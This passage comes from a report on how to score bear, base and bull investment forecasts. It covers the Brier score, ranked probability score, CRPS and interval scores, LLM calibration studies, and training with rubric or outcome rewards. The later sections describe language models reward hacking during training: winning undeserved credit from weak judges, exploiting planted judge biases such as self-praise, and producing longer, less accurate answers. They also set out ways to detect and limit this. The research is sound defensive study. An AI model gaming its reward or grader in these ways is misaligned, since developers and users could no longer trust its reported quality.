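Checking only whether each buy, hold or sell was right leaves most of the forecast unscored. The weights 30/50/20 and 25/50/25 both led to a hold, so both would get the same mark at $70 or any other price.

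Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar rule, the zero-one score, which gives a point if the outcome the forecaster called most likely happens. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, so forecasters have no reason to lie but also no reason to choose their weights carefully. The base case is the most likely outcome in all three example forecasts, so they would always score the same, as would weights of 1/98/1 and 33/34/33.

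Rewarding confidence by giving forecasters as many points as the probability they put on the outcome that happened makes things worse, because it encourages them to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes 30/50/20 and reports it can expect 0.30² + 0.50² + 0.20², or 0.38 points. The same forecaster can expect 0.50 points by claiming to be certain of the base case.

Gneiting and Raftery show how badly this linear score can mislead, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest. Each forecast combined five runs of a weather model, and the typical error was 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs implied. The researchers multiplied the spread by various factors to find which gave the best average score. Four proper scores were best with a factor between 1.6 and 2.4, while the linear score was best with a factor of one-twentieth. Anyone who used the linear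 score to choose between investment models would probably pick ones with far too narrow ranges.

### Price ranges that the grader fixes

One sound method is for the grader to set three price ranges before anyone forecasts, such as below $80, $80 to $130, and above $130 for the $100 share. The forecaster then gives a probability for each range.

When there are several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. If the share finishes at $70, the score for weights of 30/50/20 is (0.30 − 1)² + 0.50² + 0.20² = 0.78. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

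The Brier score ignores the order of the ranges. A forecaster who gave 30/20/50 would also score 0.78, although putting 50% on a price above $130 was a worse mistake than putting it on the middle range. The ranked probability score accounts for order by adding up the Brier scores for a series of thresholds, here $80 and $130 (Leutbecher, 2016, *Ensemble Verification II*, a training course for weather forecasters). The 30/50/20 forecast gave a 30% chance of finishing below $80 and an 80% chance of finishing below $130. The share finished below both, so the score is (0.30 − 1)² + (0.80 − 1)² = 0.53. The 30/20/50 forecast scores 0.74.

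| Weights | Recommendation | Brier score at $70 | Ranked probability score at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/50/20 | Hold | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 25/50/25 | Hold | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 20/50/30 | Buy | 0.98 | 0.73 |

If forecasters set their own ranges, they can get an excellent score without knowing anything. A forecaster could define the bear case as any price below $20, the base case as $20 to $300, and the bull case as any price above $300, then assign weights of 1/98/1. The Brier score would almost always be 0.0006. An honest forecaster who uses the grader's ranges and correctly assigns weights of 30/50/20 averages 0.62. Both report what they believe, as a proper score encourages, but the score doesn't stop the first from choosing ranges that make the question trivial.

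The choice of companies can have the same effect. For the earlier lognormal share with 35% volatility, the chances for the three ranges are about 26%, 51% and 23%, and a forecaster who knows them averages a score of 0.62. With 15% volatility, the chances are about 7%, 89% and 4%, and the average is 0.20. A forecaster who covers only stable companies will therefore look far more skilled than one who covers risky ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, so competing models need to forecast the same shares, on the same dates, with the same ranges. The grader also has to count every call, including those on companies that later went bankrupt or accepted a takeover.

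With fixed ranges, a small difference in the final share price can change the score sharply. The 30/50/20 forecast scores 0.78 if the share finishes at $79 and 0.38 if it finishes at $81. This adds noise, but the effect averages out over hundreds of calls.

### Scoring the three prices directly

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids the boundaries by adding up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. It can use the three scenario prices as they stand, if the grader treats the call as a 30% chance of exactly $55, a 50% chance of $110 and a 20% chance of $150. When the share finishes at $70, the calculation has three parts:

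- From $55 to $70, the forecast gave a 30% chance of finishing below each threshold, and the share didn't. This adds 0.30² × $15, or $1.35.
- From $70 to $110, it gave the same 30%, but the share did finish below. This adds 0.70² × $40, or $19.60.
- From $110 to $150, it gave 80%, and the share finished below. This adds 0.20² × $40, or $1.60.

The total is $22.55. The other two sets of weights score $25.94 and $29.80, so the order is the same as before. The score also doesn't jump at $80. With the 30/50/20 weights, it is $18.95 at $79 and $18.15 at $81.

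The CRPS is in dollars, and for a forecast of a single price it equals the size of the error, so a grader can compare three-scenario calls with ordinary price targets. An analyst who gave only a target of $110 would score $40 if the share finished at $70. If the three prices and the 30/50/20 weights were exactly right, the three-scenario call would score $17.95 on average and the single target $24.50. To compare shares with different prices, the grader can express the scores as percentages of each share's starting price.

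The CRPS is strictly proper when a forecaster can report a whole probability distribution, but a three-scenario call allows only three prices, so a forecaster who wants a good score has to work out which three to give. Let *b*, *m* and *u* be the bear, base and bull weights, and let *G* be the forecaster's own probability that the share price finishes below a given level. At each level, stating a probability *F* instead adds (*F* − *G*)² to the expected score.

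With three scenarios, *F* is 0 below the bear price, *b* between the bear and base prices, *b* + *m* between the base and bull prices, and 1 above the bull price. The forecaster chooses the three prices at which *F* jumps. *F* jumps from 0 to *b* at the bear price, so that price should be where *G* is halfway between those values, at *b*/2. Similarly, the base price should be where *G* is *b* + *m*/2, and the bull price where *G* is 1 − *u*/2.

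| Weights | Best bear price | Best base price | Best bull price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/50/20 | 15th percentile | 55th percentile | 90th percentile |
| 25/50/25 | 12.5th percentile | 50th percentile | 87.5th percentile |
| 20/50/30 | 10th percentile | 45th percentile | 85th percentile |

Bröcker (2012), in *Evaluating raw ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score*, proved the equal-weight version, which puts three prices at the 16.7th, 50th and 83.3rd percentiles. Swanson's rule doesn't follow this pattern.

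The best price for each scenario under the CRPS is the median of the range it stands for. With a 25% bear weight, for example, the best bear price is the 12.5th percentile, which splits the lowest quarter of outcomes in half. But the expected value should be calculated from the average price in each range, which can differ from the median. For the lognormal share with 35% volatility and weights of 25/50/25, the medians are about $67, $100 and $150, which give an expected value of $104.1. The averages are about $65, $101 and $159, which give the correct $106.3. A forecaster who sets prices to optimize the CRPS will therefore understate this share's expected return by about 2 percentage points, enough to turn some buys into holds.

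The simplest way to avoid this conflict is to ask the forecaster for scenario prices for the recommendation and, separately, for either probabilities for the grader's fixed ranges or a few percentiles for scoring. If the grader prefers to score the three scenario prices, they should explain in the instructions what those prices stand for.

### Bear and bull prices as percentiles

If the bear and bull prices are the 10th and 90th percentiles, the share price should finish between them 80% of the time. The interval score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times any distance by which the share price finishes outside it. As before, a lower score is better.

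If the share finishes at $70, a range of $55 to $150 scores 95, its width. A range of $85 to $130 scores 195, which is its width of 45 plus a penalty of 10 × 15 for missing by $15. If the share finishes at $110, the scores are 95 and 45. Lower scores are better, so a narrow range helps when the forecaster has good reason for it.

With a factor of ten, forecasters get the best expected score by setting the bear price at the 10th percentile of what they actually believe. Lowering the bear price by $1 widens the range, which always adds $1 to the penalty, but it reduces the penalty by $10 whenever the share finishes below the range. The change is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of finishing below is more than 10%. For a 90% range, the factor is 20.

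The interval score ignores the weights and the base price. The three example forecasts have the same prices, so they get the same score. If the base price is meant to be the median, the grader can add the distance between the base price and the final price to the interval score, and the combined score is still proper.

Checking how often the share price lands inside the range, and how wide the ranges are on average, is not enough, because a method can do well on both and still give narrow ranges when uncertainty is high. Gneiting and Raftery compared methods for making 95% ranges on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series whose volatility kept changing. Two methods each covered almost exactly 95% of the results, and one had slightly narrower ranges, with an average width of 3.79 against 4.00. But that method shrank its range to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, and its interval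 score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55. An investment model could have the same fault and still do well on both checks if it gave wide ranges for stable companies and narrow ones for risky companies.

### How well models' ranges have held up

Language models have tended to give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026.

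No model's ranges contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance would move these figures by only 2 or 3 points, so it doesn't explain the shortfall. The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, as Morgan Stanley's analysts had, but the ranges were still too narrow.

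The researchers also used a version of the interval score based on logarithms, so that questions with answers in the millions didn't outweigh those with single-digit answers. This version changed the ranking. GPT-5.1's ranges contained slightly fewer of the correct answers than GPT-5.4's, but it scored better because its ranges were narrower. Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges and still missed about a third of the answers.

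When the researchers asked for a range without specifying 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Their interval scores worsened by more than 50%. A prompt that asks for "a bear case and a bull case" without defining them is therefore likely to get narrower ranges than one that asks for the 10th and 90th percentiles.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so current models may well have closed some of the gap. Nobody seems to have published later results on this benchmark, though. Some of its questions are also very different from forecasting a share price, such as how many deaths officials would confirm from a plane crash that had already happened.

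*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested estimates of existing facts instead of forecasts. The models gave probability distributions for 178 obscure statistics, such as the average funding of companies of a certain size and location. The paper compared these with simple estimates made from five random examples. On the finance questions, every model but the smallest had a CRPS between 0.99 and 1.13 times that of the simple estimate, so these models were about as accurate as an estimate based on five companies. On the salary questions, the best model did worse, with a CRPS 2.4 times that of the simple estimate.

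On the finance questions, the models were also more confident and less accurate than the five-example estimate, and their confidence was often a poor guide to which estimates were good. But combining o4-mini's estimates with 30 real examples gave a result closer to the truth than the examples alone on 82% of the finance questions. The models in this study are old now, but the comparison is easy to repeat with new ones.

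The closest test to a bear and bull case used GPT-4o, which is now an older model. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues gave it ten years of monthly returns for a share, with the company's name removed, and asked for the next month's expected return and its 10th and 90th percentiles. They got usable answers for 485 cases between 1926 and 2023.

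| | GPT-4o | Percentiles of past returns | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns inside the 80% range | 69% | 78% | 80% |
| Returns above the 90th percentile | 19% | – | 10% |
| Returns below the 10th percentile | 11% | – | 10% |

The model's low estimates were about right, but shares beat its high estimates almost twice as often as they should have. Its range seems not to have reflected the skew in share returns. Yet its average forecast was too optimistic, at 2.0% a month when the past returns in its prompts averaged 1.38%. The shares returned 1.12%, though the sample is small enough that the gap between forecast and result could be chance. A model can therefore have a base case that is too high and a bull case that is too low. Reading the percentiles off the past returns gave better ranges than asking the model. Chen and colleagues found that different prompts didn't remove these errors.

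Models can also be underconfident. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that language models put the odds of yes-or-no events too close to 50%. For instance, a model might give 60% when 85% would be right. The system corrects this with a formula that pushes its probabilities away from 50%. The research agents from the first section, by contrast, overstated their chances of success. A three-scenario call contains both a range and a set of odds, so a grader should check separately whether the range is too narrow and whether the weights are underconfident or overconfident.

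### How many calls it takes

Suppose a model always gives the bear range a 25% weight when the true chance is 30%. After *n* independent calls, the typical random error in the observed frequency is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ *n*. The grader needs 300 calls for the 5-point gap to be twice that error. Even then, the grader would miss the problem about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 600 calls.

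Comparing two forecasters can take hundreds of calls. If the true chances are 30/50/20, a forecaster who gives those odds has an average Brier score only 0.005 better than one who gives 25/50/25, while their scores on a single call typically differ by about 0.07. The average gap reaches twice its standard error after nearly 800 calls. Telling 30/50/20 from 20/50/30 takes about 200 calls. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, found that the average CRPS in simulated weather forecasts became steady on a similar scale, after about 300 forecasts.

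Small errors in the weights therefore barely affect the Brier score, so it can only test whether a model's odds are broadly sound. If 30/50/20 is right, stating 32/50/18 worsens the average score by 0.0008. No realistic number of calls would reveal that difference, although the same change in weights turned the earlier hold into a sell.

These numbers assume that the calls are independent, but shares tend to rise and fall together. If a recession causes one company's bear case, it will cause many others too. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent calls is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of calls and *r* is the correlation between their results. If a model makes 300 calls on the same day and the correlation is 0.1, they are equivalent to 300 ÷ 30.9, or about 10 independent calls. Adding more shares hardly helps, because even a million calls on that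 day would be equivalent to only about 10 independent ones.

Forecasting each share's return relative to the market can reduce the correlation between calls. The ranges might then be "more than 20 points behind the index", "more than 30 points ahead" and everything between. If the correlation falls to 0.01, the 300 calls carry as much information as about 75 independent ones, and four such batches from separate years would be equivalent to about 300. But relative forecasts don't test whether the model can predict a market crash. That requires forecasts from many different periods, since a whole group of analysts can be wrong about the same period, as Morgan Stanley's Asian forecasts from 2007 show.

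### Waiting a year, or testing on the past

A twelve-month call takes twelve months to score, and by then the model's developer will probably have replaced it with a newer one. Making new calls every month produces results more often, but two calls on the same share that start a month apart overlap for eleven months, so their results are far from independent.

One remedy is to score the events behind the scenarios. The researched answer in the previous section gave a 30% chance that the supplier's largest customer would let its contract lapse on March 31. A grader can apply the Brier score to that probability in April without waiting for the share price. This tests the model's forecasts about contracts and products, but not its estimates of what they are worth to shareholders. One-month and three-month price forecasts also give quicker results, but a model that forecasts well over those periods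 may not do so over twelve months.

An alternative is to backtest the model by having it make forecasts for past dates, but its training data may include the results. For example, training data from 2026 may include reports of a company's collapse in 2025, which would make the model look very skilled at weighing the bear case as of January 2025. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove that information.

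Researchers have tried several ways round this:

- Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o only numbers, without the companies' names. This works for past returns, but a three-scenario call needs facts about customers and products, which would often identify the company.
- Qin and Andriushchenko used only models whose training data ended before September 2025 and questions that resolved afterwards. That requires a reliable cutoff date, and the set of usable questions shrinks with each new model.
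- Alur and colleagues found that search tools can also reveal later events, even when the researchers try to restrict them to an earlier date. They built a system to detect such leaks, and also tested their forecaster on live questions that nobody could yet answer.

The live test is the safest. The model makes its calls now, and the grader stores them with a date in a form nobody can change. A backtest can still reveal gross errors, such as ranges that are far too narrow. If a model's scores become much worse for dates after its training data ends, its earlier success probably came from memory.

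### Comparing the model with the market

An average Brier score of 0.60 means little without a baseline. Weather forecasters often use the historical record for the date and place. The equivalent for a share is a forecast made from its past price swings or its option prices, without studying the company. For the share with 35% volatility, the lognormal model gives 26/51/23, which scores 0.86 when the share finishes at $70. On that one call, the 30/50/20 forecast scores 0.08 better than the baseline and the 20/50/30 forecast scores 0.12 worse.

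The grader should average these differences over all the calls. Many people instead report a skill score, which divides the improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery note that this ratio is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, so forecasters can sometimes gain by reporting odds they don't believe. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't create this incentive, because the forecaster can't change that score.

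A baseline also lets the grader score "no edge" fairly. A model with no basis for different odds can submit the baseline's odds and get exactly the baseline's score. Making up odds brings no benefit, and lowers the score on average if they are worse than the baseline's. A model that always answers "no edge" can never beat the baseline, which is appropriate because it adds nothing to the forecast.

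A forecast can be valuable without beating the market. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the prices imply probabilities. The system did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained some information that the prices lacked. A grader can run the same test on investment calls by averaging the model's scenario weights with the baseline's and checking whether the average scores better than the baseline.

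Option prices tend to overstate the chance of a crash, so a model could beat an option-based baseline by lowering every share's bear weight by a few percentage points, without using any information about the companies. The grader can prevent this by measuring how often share prices ended up in each range in earlier years and correcting the option-based odds to match.

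## Using the scores as a training reward

A developer can train a model on either the rubric score or the outcome score. The rubric score is available the same day but depends on a judge. The outcome score is based on the share price and may take a year. Flaws in either score matter more in training than in grading, because training keeps changing the model toward whatever scores well. The evidence on training with such scores comes from medical and scientific questions, instruction following and yes-or-no forecasts, not from three-scenario calls.

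### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 scientific ones. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which a stronger model had written from a reference answer. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to one question.
2. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
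3. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. An essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9.
4. A procedure called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each reward with the average for the 16 answers. It makes the model more likely to write answers like the better-than-average ones and less likely to write answers like the rest.

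Suppose a model writes four answers about the industrial supplier, and they score 95, 60, 60 and 45 out of 100. The average is 65, so training reinforces the first answer and discourages the others, especially the last. Standard GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here about 18 points, which gives the first answer +1.63 and the last −1.09. Every word in an answer gets the same value, so training also reinforces any vague sentences in the first answer.

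If all of a model's answers to a question get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If each answer has a 10% chance of passing, all the answers will get the same result in 43% of groups of eight, and that result will nearly always be failure. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite search queries. With a reward made of several graded parts, scores differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. In the investment rubric, the model would likewise stop learning from the points for three prices and for weights that sum to 100% once every answer earned them.

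Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of reward on medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A model trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on that answer raised it to 35.9%. The judge still chose one overall mark after reading the rubric. Adding up points for each rubric item worked slightly less well, but it shows why an answer lost marks.

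A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. The investment rubric uses the same rows for every company, although several require company-specific reasons. Criteria naming the facts that matter for each company would probably be a better reward.

These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main medical evaluation. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored higher in both. The scientific models also improved on multiple-choice questions, where scores depend much less on the choice of judge.

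### What judges credit during training

Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked a training judge against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
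|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the model appeared to be learning mostly how to get undeserved credit. In medicine, models two and four times as large showed much the same pattern. The model trained with the weaker judge also declined on a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

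A judge's agreement rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform in training. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the panel on only 8% of criteria at first, but about a fifth of the new credits it gave were wrong. The model being trained changes its answers until more criteria pass, which tends to produce answers that the judge wrongly credits. The judges of financial reports in the earlier studies had similar agreement rates, so they would probably have the same problem.

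Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The investment examples below are invented.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge might accept "the customer could leave" for a criterion that requires an observable development with a date.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated. It might read "a 30% chance, given the industry's record" and assume that the answer had given the record.
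- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A remark about competition might pass as the specific cause of the bear case.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate rows should reduce the first kind, and requiring the judge to quote the sentence that meets each criterion should reduce the second.

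### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't correct for something the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of models compared answers from before and after training. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't.

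On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness. They lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The likely reason is that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. The share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about accuracy or things to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and they ran each setup once. They also used models rather than doctors to judge overall quality, though a fall in factual correctness is hard to attribute to the judges' taste.

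The 100-point investment rubric has a milder form of this imbalance. By a rough count, 65 of its points are for including something, and 35 are for correct arithmetic, a consistent recommendation and accurate facts. If passing the four rows checked by code becomes a condition for being scored, 55 of the remaining 65 points, or 85%, are for including something. The rows that reward inclusion reject generic reasons, but a model could still add doubtful claims about customers and products until one passed. Deducting points for every claim that the sources don't support would discourage this. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such negative criteria but didn't test them.

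### How fast models find a judge's biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created biases on purpose in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scored answers normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if an answer had a certain feature. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded when it began to exploit the bonus.

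| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

The model found a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded was common in good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the ordinary score discouraged it for hundreds of steps. Once the model found a bias, its use of the feature usually increased quickly. The exception was the format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when told to.

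These are only six cases with one small model. If the pattern holds for investment calls, the first scoring biases a model learns to exploit will favor features that good analysis also has, such as precise figures and named customers. Those biases are also the hardest to notice, because readers rarely object to extra figures.

Self-praise did the most damage, even though it started late. On the medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after ordinary training, but only 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The training reward rose during that run, so it would not have revealed the drop.

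Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for this kind of exploitation without access to the unbiased scores. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the model is exploiting and then searches for when the exploitation began. The best version found all six cases, and its estimates of when they began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six.

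### Changing the rubric during and before training

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy, leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All the answers to a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. The table shows scores that a stronger judge gave the largest of the three models on tests outside its training data.

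| | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The largest late gains across the three model sizes were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

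Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, dropout saved 7 points, while stopping training at the best time would have saved 17. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, but a developer needs it only for occasional checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned what the rubric required. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

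A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote bad answers that met every criterion in a rubric. If a separate judge confirmed that an answer had a serious flaw, another agent revised the rubric to catch it. This continued for up to seven rounds.

The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. The number of criteria hardly changed. When the researchers used the rubrics to train three models, the repaired ones gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Writing out the bad answers was important, because an agent that only described possible flaws raised accuracy to just 71.7%.

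These were general questions, not financial ones, and a mistaken judge could add a bad criterion. Still, the method would suit the investment rubric, because the first agent looks for answers like the template answer in the earlier section, which scored 100 under presence criteria.

### Rewarding the forecast

None of these remedies makes the probabilities accurate, because a rubric score doesn't depend on what the share price does. To train for accuracy, a developer can use the Brier score as the reward, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The drawback, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), is that a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite good support.

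Suppose the true odds for a share are 30% bear, 50% base and 20% bull, and a model writes one answer with those odds and another with the bear and bull odds swapped. The correct answer scores higher if the bear case happens, the wrong one scores higher if the bull case happens, and they tie in the base case. So when the scores differ, the wrong answer scores higher 40% of the time. Training needs many outcomes to cancel out such errors, and those outcomes should come from different periods. A model trained only on a year of rising prices will learn to put high weights on the bull case.

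Standard GRPO also pushes the model toward certainty, because it divides differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model says 90% in one answer and 100% in another. The 100% answer's Brier score is better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. The 90% answer therefore scores better on average, since 10% of 0.19 is more than 90% of 0.01. But when GRPO compares only these two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap between them. The 100% answer then gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training favors it.

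*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a model trained on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both.

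The best trained system, which combined seven forecasts for each question, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, and the market's prices scored 0.151. Training on outcomes improved the model's forecasts, but they were still much less accurate than the market's prices, which is the comparison that matters to an investor.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence level. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. On questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. In mathematics, the gap was 0.10, compared with 0.26.

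An answer with a probability *p* of being correct, and an honest confidence level, has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. This doesn't hold for every proper score. With the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets a higher reward of 0.

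Applying this reward to a recommendation with a conviction level would train a model to make bad investment calls. The drug company in the earlier example is a buy even though its share has a 60% chance of falling. If "sell" counts as correct when the share falls, the expected reward is 0.36 for "sell" and 0.16 for "buy". It is safer to reward the odds and use code to derive the recommendation from them.

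*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) supports separating the two uses. For questions where the model had to name the answer, adding correctness to the Brier score worked best, because the model learned little about hard questions from the Brier score alone. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used only the Brier score.

### Which scoring rule to use

All strictly proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they penalize particular mistakes differently. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in training in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five rules on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, then tested it on 965 others. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation, because it changes how much the model gains from reporting honest probabilities.

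The spherical score is another standard scoring rule. Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) is most sensitive to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
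| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would score about 0.204. Training with any of the five rules improved on the untrained model, which had given too few low probabilities. The models trained with the Brier and logarithmic scores were about equally accurate, but the Brier model was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the logarithmic model's forecasts had less random variation. An investor who ranks many shares might prefer the Brier model, while one who acts on single forecasts might prefer the logarithmic model.

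The researchers trained the model only once with most of the scoring rules. When they repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with different random starting points, the small differences in accuracy varied, but the contrast between information and random variation remained. The choice between those two scores appears to matter much less than using a proper score at all. None of the questions asked for the odds of three price ranges, so applying even that conclusion to investment calls is a guess.

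### Why a bonus for conviction does harm

A developer who dislikes hedging may be tempted to reward conviction directly. Suppose the reward for a yes-or-no forecast is the negative Brier score plus a bonus for distance from 50%:

−(*p* − *y*)² + *b* × |*p* − 0.5|

Here *p* is the stated probability, *y* is the result (1 or 0), and *b* is the size of the bonus. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q*, and states a *p* above 0.5, has an expected reward of:

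−(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*) + *b*(*p* − 0.5)

The slope with respect to *p* is −2(*p* − *q*) + *b*, which is zero when *p* = *q* + *b*/2. For any belief above 50%, the best report is therefore too high by *b*/2, up to a limit of 100%. Below 50%, it is too low by the same reasoning. If *b* is 0.2, a forecaster who believes 55% does best by reporting 65%, and one who believes 45% does best by reporting 35%.

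A forecaster who thinks an event has exactly a 50% chance does best by saying either 40% or 60%, so no forecaster has a reason to state a probability between those two. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 90% or more does best by saying 100%, which hides the difference between a probable event and a nearly certain one.

The exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by (*b*/2)², or 0.01, unless the reported probability reaches the 100% limit. The best rule in Turtel and colleagues' 2026 comparison improved the score by only 0.021, so the bonus would cancel almost half of a gain that size.

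The bonus would worsen overconfidence in models such as the research agents in the first section, though it could offset some of the excessive caution that Alur and colleagues found in language models. A proper score without the bonus discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution.

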